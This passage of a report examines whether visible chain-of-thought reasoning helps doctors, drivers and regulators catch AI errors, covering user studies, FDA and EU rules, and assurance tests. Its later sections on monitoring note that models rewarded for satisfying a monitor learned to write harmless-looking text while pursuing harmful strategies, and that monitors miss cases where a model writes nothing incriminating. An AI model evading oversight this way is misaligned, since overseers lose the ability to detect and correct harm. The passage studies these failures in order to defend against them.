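Specialists may benefit more directly. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately with explanations than with predictions alone. The researchers compared the size of the gain with experience for 61 of them and found no relationship. But an average gain doesn't show whether the dermatologists rejected more of the wrong predictions.

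### When the reader knows something the model doesn't

A doctor often has information that isn't in the model's input. She may know that a patient never takes his evening tablets, or see that he looks much sicker than his blood tests suggest. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people still use such knowledge after reading a model's reasoning.

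In an online experiment, 752 people played hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, the participants also had a rating for personality, which mattered more than either of the others, and the researchers told them that the model didn't have it. Participants made their own decision about each candidate, saw the model's recommendation, and then made a final decision. Some saw none of the model's reasoning, some saw a brief version, and others saw an extensive one.

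Once participants had the extra rating, they agreed with the model 77.3% of the time when it showed no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. Those who saw reasoning were deferring more to a model that they knew was missing the most important fact. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning. The gains were smaller with reasoning partly because it had already made participants slightly more accurate on the first 20 candidates, when following the model was sensible.

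The effect is modest, about four extra decisions in a hundred. It is also unclear how closely participants read the reasoning, which appeared at 20 words a second, about five times ordinary reading speed. That may be why the reasoning's length made no difference, and why merely seeing a model reason could have been enough to persuade people. Chen and colleagues note that doctors might be less impressed because they trust their own knowledge, or more impressed if the reasoning uses their profession's jargon.

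### Which errors readers notice

Readers can catch a mistake from the text only if it contains some sign of the mistake. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues planted errors in a model's reasoning about moral questions that each combined a picture with a short text. They showed each of 800 crowd workers a single piece of reasoning. Some pieces were clean, while others left out a key step, contradicted themselves, or mentioned something that wasn't in the picture or text. The workers then answered whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

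They flagged 69.0% of the contradictions (62.6 to 75.4) and 66.3% of the invented details (59.5 to 72.6), but only 39.4% of the omissions (32.6 to 46.6). They also flagged 15.5% of the clean texts. Suppose 20 of every 100 explanations leave out something important and the other 80 are sound. At those rates, a reader would flag about 8 of the 20 and 12 of the 80, so most of her flags would be wrong and she would miss 12 omissions. Park and colleagues also examined the unaltered reasoning of six models and found that omissions were the most common error. Models that checked the text for errors were bad at finding omissions too.

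Confident phrases such as "without doubt" cut workers' odds of flagging an error by almost 40% compared with neutral wording, but hardly changed how much workers trusted the model. Developers could remove such phrases fairly easily.

Park and colleagues also found that workers who agreed with the verdict trusted the model more and flagged fewer errors. The researchers see this as a sign that people judge reasoning by whether they like its conclusion. Noticing an error could also have led workers to disagree with the verdict, and average trust did fall from 3.2 to 2.2 on a seven-point scale when the text contained invented details. All the workers saw reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether they would have judged the verdicts better without it. They may also have been unusually alert because the first question told them to look for errors, a reminder that busy doctors don't get.

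### What earns a doctor's trust

Some models consult outside sources as they reason. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's o3 with and without tools such as a literature search and clinical calculators. In one case, a young woman with poorly controlled asthma had a racing heartbeat. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment. With tools, it checked whether adenosine was safe for someone with asthma, found a guideline warning against it and recommended verapamil instead. A doctor can check that guideline faster than she could evaluate a long argument about the heart.

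Three physicians reviewed 315 cases and preferred the reasoning that used tools in 265 of them (84%). In 119 of those 265 cases, the main reason was its references to literature and guidelines. When they rejected the reasoning that used tools, their most common complaint was that it kept repeating itself without making progress.

The study's figures on over-reliance are much weaker evidence. Physicians ranked the answers of three models, and Yan and colleagues counted a wrong answer in first place as over-reliance. They found 49 such cases for the version with tools and 67 for the version without. But one answer had to come first even if all three were wrong, and ranking an answer first doesn't mean the physician would have used it on a patient. The researchers also counted right answers ranked second or third as unjustified distrust, with 5 cases for the version with tools and 37 for the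 version without. If both versions were right, at least one still had to count as distrusted. The study had too few cases, and too few physicians (three), to conclude that visible tools make doctors better at telling right advice from wrong.

### Why the results differ

Readers' expertise in the particular task probably explains some of the disagreement. The radiologists averaged nearly 14 years' experience and could check the model's claims against the scan. The lay people could look at the mole, but they had to learn from the explanation what to look for, so the explanation shaped the judgement they were supposed to use to check it. Specialists reading outside their field may also be less able to check an explanation than their titles suggest, which would put them closer to the lay people.

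Checking the reasoning also takes time. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for silent reading, the average chain of thought in the radiology experiment takes 47 seconds to read, and the average diagnosis-only reply takes 16. A doctor who sees 30 patients would spend an extra 15 minutes reading the longer replies. If she doesn't have that time, she may skim them and get little more than an impression that the model was thorough.

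A doctor may keep her own judgement better if she decides before seeing the AI's suggestion. Xu and colleagues found that the share of deferential physicians in the written-explanation group was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's suggestion came first. However, the order made no significant difference to physicians' final accuracy, and Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions helped doctors more than late ones. Early advice can bring up a disease the doctor hadn't thought of, but it can also stop her from thinking of others. Deciding first also doesn't fully prevent deference, since participants in the hiring experiment always decided first and still deferred more after seeing the reasoning.

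Whether people catch a mistake may depend most on the kind of mistake. In the apixaban example, the doctor could find the wrong dose by checking the old man's weight, but careful reading wouldn't have revealed the missing carbamazepine. The radiology experiment gave visible reasoning a good chance to help, because every wrong diagnosis in the chain-of-thought group came with a wrong explanation, which an expert could in principle have noticed. Even so, radiologists in that group followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis.

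In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) think developers should stop asking models to give users reasons. They point out that a reader may accept a wrong answer even when the model's account of it is faithful. They cite earlier studies of clinicians. In one, certain explanations made doctors more likely to follow wrong recommendations. In another, some participants responded to an explanation that contradicted known medical facts by saying "the model must know something I don't".

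Their recommendation goes further than the evidence supports for specialists, since the radiologists who read a chain of thought diagnosed more accurately than those who saw only a diagnosis, and followed no more wrong advice. The recommendation is more convincing for patients, but the ratings Afolabi and colleagues collected can't settle the question, because they measured how much lay people trusted the replies, not whether anyone acted on a wrong one.

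### Reading in a moving car

These experiments tested doctors and online participants on written cases and still pictures, so their results apply to cars only by analogy. A person in a moving car has much less time to read the system's reasoning. Suppose a driving model writes "Nudge right because a stopped truck is blocking the left side of the lane ahead." Reading those 15 words takes 3.75 seconds at 240 words a minute. At 30 metres a second, a normal motorway speed, the car travels about 112 metres in that time. If the person then takes a second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car travels another 94 metres before it stops. At 50 km/h, the car still travels 52 metres while the person reads.

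The text may also be out of date by the time she finishes reading it. Alpamayo plans 6.4 seconds ahead, so the 3.75 seconds she spends reading take up more than half of the manoeuvre that the sentence describes. NVIDIA reported a delay of 99 milliseconds on the road, so the model could produce more than 35 new plans in that time if it replanned continuously.

A safety driver, who sits behind the wheel during tests and takes over if the car makes a mistake, should be watching the road for those 3.75 seconds. Spoken explanations would let her keep her eyes on the road, but speech is slower. At 150 words a minute, the same sentence takes six seconds, during which a car at motorway speed travels 180 metres. A reassuring sentence could also delay her in taking over. If she hears that the car is slowing for a pedestrian, she may wait for it to slow, but Yu and colleagues found that Alpamayo-1.5's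 path often departed from its written plan even when the plan was sound. A warning tone from software that compares the text with the path would suit her better.

Passengers usually can't steer or brake, so explanations do little to help them catch mistakes in time. At most, they might use an emergency stop button. Like the lay people in the skin experiment, they probably also lack the training to judge the explanations. If a car gives a fluent explanation after every odd manoeuvre, passengers may become more comfortable with it without getting better at recognising danger.

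Remote operators can have more time than safety drivers to check a car's reasoning. If a driverless car stops beside an obstruction and requests help, an operator can spend several seconds comparing its explanation with the camera feeds. The experiments on people suggest that she should look at the video first. Alpamayo-1.5's explanations sometimes included details that the images didn't support, so an operator who read the explanation first could end up looking for a vehicle in the wrong lane. If the car is still moving, she faces the same time limits as the safety driver, and the video link adds a delay.

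### A trial with the reasoning switched on and off

A trial could settle much of this by giving doctors the same recommendations on cases in their own specialty, showing the reasoning to some and hiding it from others. A third group would see filler of the same length, such as a textbook description of the recommended treatment, to separate the effect of the model's reasons from the effect of reading any fluent medical text. The cases would be simulated so that wrong advice couldn't harm a patient.

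Researchers would plant two kinds of wrong advice. In one, the text would contain an error that a doctor could catch by checking the chart, such as the wrong weight for the old man. In the other, every sentence would be true, but the text would omit a decisive fact, such as his carbamazepine. Half the doctors in each group would record their own decision before seeing the advice, and all would work under the time pressure of an ordinary clinic.

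Most of the advice in the trial should be right, as it would be in practice, because doctors who see an error in every second case soon become suspicious. The trial must therefore be large to include enough wrong advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 30% to 20% in how often doctors follow wrong advice, researchers need about 290 answers to wrong advice in each group, nearly three times as many as in the radiology experiment. If each doctor saw 20 cases and the advice was wrong in two, that would take at least 145 doctors per group. Testing the two kinds of error separately would take about twice as many. The trial would need still more doctors because answers from the same doctor tend to be similar.

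Researchers would mainly measure how often doctors followed wrong advice, how often they rejected right advice, how accurate their final decisions were, and how long they took. Reasoning text would pass if it made doctors less likely to follow wrong advice without making them more likely to reject right advice. The same design would work for remote operators, with recorded road scenes in place of charts. For safety drivers, researchers would use a simulator and measure how quickly they took over and how long they looked away from the road. If the filler protected people as well as the real reasoning did, the benefit would come from slowing down before deciding, and a hospital could get that from a short compulsory pause.

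## What medical and vehicle regulators require

None of the medical or vehicle rules described here mentions chain of thought. But one American law gives legal weight to reasons that a doctor can check, so reasoning text may help a developer avoid device regulation. Driving regulators mostly want evidence of how safely a system behaves and don't require explanations of its decisions.

### When American software escapes device regulation

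The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. The U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use* requires that exempt software be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. The software must also work with medical information such as symptoms and test results, and support her decision rather than make it for her.

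The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images or signals such as heart tracings. A model that reads chest X-rays or photographs of moles is therefore a device, however clear its explanations are. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance on the exemption, also treats software that advises patients as a device. The guidance, dated 29 January 2026, isn't legally binding.

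One example in the guidance, similar to the bladder infection case, is software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Software that gives a single answer normally falls outside the exemption, but the FDA says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. If two drugs were suitable for the woman on warfarin, the software would have to offer both.

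The FDA recommends that developers meet the review condition by stating who the software is for, which inputs it needs, and how they built and tested it. The software should also show the doctor the relevant facts about her patient and flag any that are missing. For the apixaban dose, it could display the man's age, weight and creatinine beside the label's rule, with a warning if the chart has no weight. A chain of thought might include the patient's facts and the rule, but it wouldn't describe how the developer tested the software. A developer could also provide all the recommended information without a chain of thought.

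The FDA says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the condition, whatever explanation it provides, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble might qualify, but software that predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours doesn't, and neither does a sepsis alarm. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has never said exactly when a decision becomes time-critical. A family doctor with two minutes per prescription probably isn't making a time-critical decision, but she may not have time to check the reasoning either.

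The FDA is concerned about automation bias, which it considers to include both following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. But in its guidance, the FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test whether users can review the basis for the software's advice. It doesn't tell developers to measure how often doctors follow wrong advice.

### Whether unfaithful text could meet the condition

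The statute doesn't specify whether the "basis" of a recommendation means its medical grounds or the computation that produced it. The medical grounds are the facts about the patient, the evidence, and the rule that connects them to the advice. A doctor can review all of these without knowing the computation.

Most of the guidance concerns the medical grounds. It calls for sources the doctor can understand, such as clinical guidelines, and allows a general description of the AI methods. On this reading, plausible but unfaithful text could satisfy the part of the condition about the individual patient, if its claims were true and it omitted nothing medically important.

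In a contrasting example, the guidance describes software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the patient's records and the radiologist's report. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and clearly stated its purpose and users. The FDA still classifies it as a device, partly because the doctor can't find out which "key variables" influenced the recommendations. The other reasons are that the software doesn't adequately disclose its inputs or give enough detail about the data used to develop and test it.

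If the FDA applied that reasoning strictly, an explanation that misrepresents how the model reached its advice could fail the FDA's requirements. In the case of the two men with chest tightness, the model's stated reasons were medically sound but omitted insurance, which had changed its advice. The uninsured man's doctor could review every stated reason and still not know a key variable. But the guidance doesn't describe any test of whether the variables shown to the doctor are the ones that influenced the advice.

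In practice, software with unfaithful explanations could probably still be treated as exempt. A developer that considers its software exempt doesn't need the FDA's permission to sell it, so officials probably won't test the explanations beforehand. Because the exemption spares developers the cost of device review, they have a reason to add convincing explanations. The exemption also depends on what the software is intended to do, and a developer can sincerely intend doctors to review advice that they end up following anyway, as radiologists sometimes did in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues.

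Under the U.S. Code, the FDA can regulate otherwise exempt software if it finds that using the software would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The agency must publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comments. It must also consider whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the software's advice. Tests showing that a product's explanations often omit what changed its recommendations could support such a finding.

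### Generative AI that counts as a device

When software is a medical device, its developer generally has to show that it is safe and effective, and an explanation can't replace that evidence. The FDA is still deciding what evidence to ask for when a device uses generative AI, which produces text or other new content. In August it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it says is neither draft nor final guidance. The public had until 19 October to respond, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the agency had received hundreds of comments. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* quotes the official in charge of digital health as saying the goal is "formal policy guidance".

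Under the FDA's discussion paper, developers would test the finished product, including their configuration of it, instead of relying on tests of the underlying model. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, lists ten areas for testing in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). They include false confidence, automation bias, performance for different groups of patients, and consistency when testers repeat or paraphrase a question. Comparing groups of patients could expose an influence that the visible reasoning leaves out, such as insurance.

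The paper also ties the amount of evidence to risk, which rises with how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Software for patients may count as riskier because patients can't check its answers, and an instruction is still an instruction if it comes with "talk to your doctor". The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics welcomes that trade, which would also lower its clients' costs before launch.

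A developer can avoid much of the problem by not letting the language model make the decision. In December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc that Innolitics describes as a fixed protocol with a conversational interface. The steps of a fixed protocol can faithfully explain its decision, as they would in a program that applied the apixaban rule.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI in products that need outside certification under certain EU safety laws, such as the one for medical devices. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs this certification. The Act also lists some high-risk uses directly, including triage of emergency patients.

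Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and limits and, where applicable, include information that helps explain its output. Under Article 14, developers must design the system so that people can oversee it, override it and stay aware of automation bias. Visible reasoning could help a hospital interpret and oversee a system, but neither article requires written reasons for each recommendation. A developer that relied on reasoning text to make the output interpretable would arguably need evidence that the text reflected how the system reached its output, since misleading text could defeat the purpose of Article 13.

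Hospitals will have to wait for these protections because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed the Act's high-risk duties. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists directly, including emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

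Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation, but only for decisions based on AI systems whose uses the Act lists directly. If a hospital left a patient waiting because of an AI triage system, she could ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. A patient whose radiologist used an AI device would have no such right under this article. The duty to explain falls on the hospital, so copying out the model's reasoning might not be enough. If the triage patient's address had lowered her priority and the copied reasoning mentioned only her symptoms, the hospital would have misinformed her.

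EU data protection law comes closer to requiring a faithful explanation. In a 2025 case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that the person affected had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which a company could find out by rerunning the case with altered data. But this right covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so it wouldn't normally apply when a doctor makes her own decision.

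The AI Act applies to cars only indirectly. It leaves them under the EU's vehicle approval laws and requires the European Commission to take its requirements for high-risk AI systems into account when writing new rules under those laws. Articles 13 and 14 therefore don't directly require a carmaker to make its driving model's output interpretable.

### What driving regulators ask for

Many countries, including those of the EU, base their vehicle rules on regulations agreed at the United Nations. One of these, UN Regulation 157, has covered automated lane keeping since 2021. It requires a driver to be ready to take over, and authorities check how the manufacturer manages safety as well as how the car performs. The car must record events such as the system switching on or off, a request for the driver to take over, an emergency manoeuvre or a collision. Investigators can use these records to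 tell whether the driver or the system was driving at a given time, but the records don't have to include the system's reasons.

A broader UN regulation would cover all automated driving systems. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026, with a final vote scheduled for June and the regulation due to take effect in early 2027. Under the draft, a manufacturer must have a safety management system, meaning documented procedures for finding and controlling risks during development and after sale. It must also present a safety case, pass tests on tracks and public roads, record data, and report safety problems once its cars are in use. The draft doesn't require the manufacturer to provide the car's reasons for each manoeuvre.

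Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company legally responsible for how an authorised car drives itself. The government must set safety principles aimed at making these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Companies will have to share safety information, and inspectors will investigate incidents to prevent similar ones rather than assign blame. The Law Commissions, whose report led to the Act, recommended that companies submit a safety case when they apply for authorisation. Later regulations will set much of the detail, and the government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

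The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give the authorities false or misleading safety information. A company could be taking a legal risk if it told inspectors that a car had turned because of a parked truck, and its only evidence was an explanation written by the car's model. It would be safer to report that the model wrote this explanation and say whether anyone had tested the text's influence on the car's path.

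The United States has no federal approval process for automated driving. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment and crash protection. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls. Its standing order, last amended in June 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. They have five days if, for example, someone died or went to hospital, or the car hit a pedestrian. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in 2026, the SELF DRIVE Act, would add a duty to prepare a safety case.

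NHTSA's crash reports must include the company's written account of what happened. An investigator can ask for more records, including any reasoning text the company has kept.

Engineers also follow technical standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a sensor that stops working. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, as when a working vision system mistakes a cyclist for a road sign. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for a self-driving vehicle should include.

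### How much depends on the reader

Visible reasoning could matter most legally in American decision-support software, which can be exempt from device regulation when a doctor is able to review its advice. Faithful reasoning text is valuable there because the doctor may be the only person outside the company who checks the product. But the FDA withholds the exemption where readers are least able to check the advice, such as in emergencies or when software advises patients directly. Once software counts as a device, evidence of its performance matters more than its visible reasoning. The EU will also require such evidence, along with human oversight, so a European hospital will still depend partly on a doctor noticing mistakes.

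Driving regulators can't rely on someone reading the system's reasoning in the same way. The FDA's reasoning about urgent decisions implies that nobody in a moving car could independently review the basis for a manoeuvre. Regulation 157 requires the driver to respond to requests to take over, but not to judge the system's reasons. The other driving rules rely mainly on companies' safety evidence and on reports of what goes wrong.

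Unfaithful text therefore does less damage to a driving regulator's case for allowing a car on the road, unless the carmaker used the text as part of its safety evidence. It could still mislead a crash investigator. The investigator may also have no text to examine, because none of these driving rules specifically requires a carmaker to store it.

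## What assurance would justify relying on it

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to "a given context". A developer who wants people to rely on reasoning text should therefore make a specific claim about a specific use, say what result would refute it, and have a fallback ready.

### Five tests

Five tests cover most of these claims, starting with the link between the text and the decision and ending with the effects on people.

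| Test | What a good result supports | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Change the meaning of the text and watch the decision | The text influences the decision | The text is true, or includes everything that mattered |
| Compare the text with the action | The text is a usable guide to what the system is about to do | The text caused the action, or the action is safe |
| Plant a known influence and look for it in the text | The model usually discloses influences of that kind | The model discloses influences that nobody planted |
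| Give readers planted errors | Readers catch more errors of those kinds when they see the text | Readers will catch other kinds, or the text is faithful |
| Measure outcomes for patients or on the road | The whole system, including its users, is safe enough | The text made it safer, unless some people worked without the text |

Someone who runs a downloadable model can do all five. A hospital that rents a hosted model usually can't insert altered reasoning, so it has to skip the first.

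A failed test is often more conclusive than a passed one. If reversing the reasoning text never changes a car's path, an investigator can stop treating the text as a cause. If it does change the path, she still has to check whether the original text was true. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about planted hints. A model that rarely mentions them is writing unfaithful text, but one that usually mentions them may still leave out other influences or include steps that had no effect.

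Barez and colleagues also suggest a screening method that takes fewer resources, in which a second model is trained on pairs of reasoning texts for the same question. In each pair, one text would have contributed to the answer, and the other would be plausible but irrelevant to it. The second model could then screen new texts by their wording alone. The researchers leave open whether it would learn anything meaningful, so a hospital couldn't yet rely on its results.

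### How many clean results are enough

If a system fails at a rate *p*, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/*n*. So 300 trials without a failure support a rate below 1%, and 30,000 support a rate below 1 in 10,000. For a tool that makes 200 recommendations a day, the 1% bound allows an average of up to two failures a day, and the 1 in 10,000 bound allows up to one every 50 days.

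A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so a team that sees one failure in 300 trials can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1.6%. If the team fixes the fault and reruns the same 300 cases, a clean result doesn't restore the 1% claim, because the team has now fitted the system to those cases and needs new ones to test it.

The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Running ten patients' records 30 times each doesn't produce 300 independent trials. If a model misreads charts from one laboratory, it may fail on every patient whose blood went there, and a test that included none of those patients would miss the problem.

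### Checking advice before acting on it

To justify relying on visible reasoning, a clinic needs to show that its doctors follow wrong advice less often when they can see the reasoning, and reject right advice no more often. A trial with planted errors tests this directly. The claim fails if doctors follow wrong advice just as often with the reasoning as without it. If the reasoning helps only with errors that are visible in the text, the claim should be narrowed to those errors.

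Even a successful trial may leave too many errors. Suppose a tool gives wrong advice for 5% of patients, and doctors follow that advice 30% of the time, as radiologists shown a chain of thought did in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues. Then 1.5% of patients get the wrong treatment. To reduce that to 1 in 1,000, doctors would have to follow only 2% of the wrong advice. It seems more realistic to improve the advice and add a check that doesn't depend on careful reading.

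If the claim fails, the hospital can hide the reasoning and show the recommendation beside facts taken directly from the chart, such as the patient's age, weight, kidney function and current medicines. The doctor would then see the old man's carbamazepine whether or not the model had considered it.

### Explaining a failure afterwards

An investigator needs to show that the stored text is what the model wrote at the time, and that the stated reason affected what the system did. That requires the original input, the text, the exact version of the model and its random settings. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that recommend keeping records of AI agents' activity in storage that nobody can later alter. The guidelines cover only training, but a hospital or carmaker could store its records the same way.

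Suppose a car's model wrote that the lane was clear, and the car hit a cyclist. An investigator reruns the scene 50 times with the original sentence, and the car hits the cyclist 45 times. She then corrects the sentence and reruns the scene 50 more times. If the collisions fall to five, the false sentence probably contributed to the crash. If the car still hits the cyclist 44 times, she should look for the cause in the images or the car's recent motion. She should also test a reworded sentence that is still false, in case any change of wording changes the car's path.

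The claim fails if the replay doesn't reproduce the crash, or if correcting the sentence has no more effect than rewording it. A good average result in the laboratory can't replace the replay, because the text may influence the path in some scenes but not others. If the claim fails, the investigator has to rely on sensor recordings, the list of detected objects and reruns with altered images. A hospital investigating a hosted model can rerun the case with altered facts if the provider still offers the same version.

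### Warning of misconduct

A developer who makes a claim about an automated warning system should specify the misconduct it detects, its detection rate and its false-alarm rate. For example, a developer might claim that a monitor catches 90% of a hospital agent's attempts to change patient records without authorization, and flags 1% of innocent cases. Testers can check both rates by planting such attempts among ordinary work and counting the alarms.

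At those rates, most of the alarms would be false if misconduct is rare. Suppose one case in 10,000 is dangerous. The monitor has a 90% chance of catching it but also flags about 100 of the 9,999 innocent cases, so only about one alarm in 112 is real. Staff who have dismissed dozens of false alarms may dismiss the real one too. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 11,000, and the developer would need to test roughly 33,000 innocent cases without a false alarm to show that it was that low.

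A second monitor could recheck the cases the first one flags. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, about 45% of the remaining alarms would be real, but the two monitors together would catch only 81% of dangerous cases.

The hospital could instead act when either monitor raises an alarm. Two monitors that each miss 10% of dangerous cases would together miss 1% if they failed independently, but monitors that read the same text probably don't. Suppose the model writes nothing incriminating in 5% of dangerous cases, so both monitors miss all of these. If each monitor misses 10% overall and their other misses are independent, together they miss about 5.3%. More monitors of the same text could not bring this below 5%. A rule that blocks any change to a signed record would help more, because it doesn't depend on what the model wrote.

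AI companies also describe monitoring as one safeguard among several. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, calls it a layer of defence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers, including isolating the model from the internet, so that if one fails, the others can limit the harm.

The claim about the monitor fails if testers can get the model to commit the misconduct while writing innocent-looking text. The hospital should then restrict what the agent can do, for example by removing its permission to change records.

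### A monitor that compares text with path

Yu and colleagues built and tested three versions of a monitor that raises an alarm when a car's planned path doesn't match the model's written reasoning. The simplest searches the reasoning for about 200 phrases and checks whether the path contains the manoeuvres they describe. In the other two, an AI judge scores the match from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 triggers an alarm. One of these gives the judge only the path's coordinates and speeds. The other, the lane-aware version, also uses a detailed map to tell the judge how far the car will be from the centre of its lane, so that following a bend doesn't look like a swerve.

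They tested the monitors on the 100 Alpamayo-1.5 texts that people had judged reliable, which included 26 mismatches and nine unsafe paths.

| Version and judge | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms on matching pairs (of 74) | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 9 | 13 | 2 | 0.002 seconds |
| Coordinates only, Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 5 | Not measured |
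| Lane-aware, Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 7 | Not measured |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 7 | 3.75 seconds |
| Lane-aware, Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 7 | 30.5 seconds |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 7 | 0.10 seconds |

With Opus 5.5 as the judge, the map cut the false alarms from 15 to 4 and helped catch three more mismatches. Two simple safety monitors that ignored the text flagged at most four of the nine unsafe paths, although Yu and colleagues say stronger monitors might do better.

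A judge has to be fast because the driving model can produce a new plan every tenth of a second. Jev 1.14, which gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, was the only lane-aware judge that came close to keeping up. But it flagged 38 of the 91 safe paths. Some of these flags were for real mismatches that happened to be harmless, but a car that braked hard for every flag would be dangerous in traffic.

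Engineers can reduce false alarms by accepting more misses. When Yu and colleagues required two alarms in a row from the Qwen judge, the share of alarms that were real mismatches rose from 58% to 88%, but the share of mismatches caught fell from 88% to 60%. They suggest a strict threshold for disruptive responses, such as a fallback manoeuvre, and a looser one for minor ones, such as saving the plan for review.

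The test also left out many of the most worrying cases. People had already removed the 50 unreliable texts, which nobody could do in a moving car, and eight of the full collection's 17 unsafe paths came with those texts. If a model misses a pedestrian, writes that the road is clear and drives on, its text and path match even though the path is unsafe. Yu and colleagues also worked from recorded plans, so they don't know whether acting on the alarms would prevent crashes.

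### Training the text to match

Developers can train a model to produce fewer mismatches instead of catching them on the road. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) first used 200 scenes to compare Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The later version's paths were often better even where its reasoning had not improved or had got worse. Rewarding good driving alone therefore doesn't reliably improve the written reasoning.

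They then trained a driving model that describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names the manoeuvre and draws a path. A second model, called Pinocchio, checked five links:

- whether the description fits the images
- whether the justification follows from the description
- whether the manoeuvre follows from the justification
- whether the path carries out the manoeuvre
- whether the path fits the justification

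Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled Pinocchio's training examples. On a sample of 100 texts, its labels matched those of the majority of four human judges 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link. Training rewarded the driving model for passing Pinocchio's checks and for staying close to a human driver's path.

On about 20,000 German scenes that the model hadn't seen, all five links held 61.4% of the time, compared with 43.4% for a version rewarded only for its path. The model's path fitted its justification 71.1% of the time, compared with 59.1% for the other version. Its average distance from the human driver's path was slightly greater, at 4.32 metres compared with 4.17.

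The text now seems to describe the scene more accurately, since the description fitted the images 69.2% of the time, up from 51.7%. A version rewarded for reasoning like an expert did even better, at 76.9%. But Gemini had labelled Pinocchio's training examples before it judged these results, so the model may partly have learned to write what Gemini accepts. Having people judge a fresh sample would help settle that.

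The scores show better agreement between text and path, but not that the text became more faithful about what produced the path. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can write fully consistent text and still compute its path in some other way. They didn't edit the trained model's text to see whether its path changed to match, so the scores don't show that the text had more causal influence on the path.

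They also used Gemini to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. The trained model responded properly in both its text and its path in 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. Foutter and colleagues describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to about five scenes instead of three.

Training against a checker can also make the checker less useful. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers rewarded models for text that satisfied a monitor, and the models learned to write harmless-looking text while carrying out harmful strategies. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines say automated graders shouldn't see a model's chain of thought during training. A carmaker that trains with Pinocchio should use a different checker on the road, because the driving model may have learned to pass Pinocchio's checks without driving more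 safely.

### Safety cases that rest on chain of thought

Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, proposes a safety case in two parts. Developers first show that a model can't do a particular kind of serious harm without writing out its reasoning. They then show that a monitor would catch any written reasoning that made the harm possible. The written reasoning doesn't have to be faithful in general. The model may write irrelevant steps or leave out harmless reasoning, as long as it can't plan the harm without being caught.

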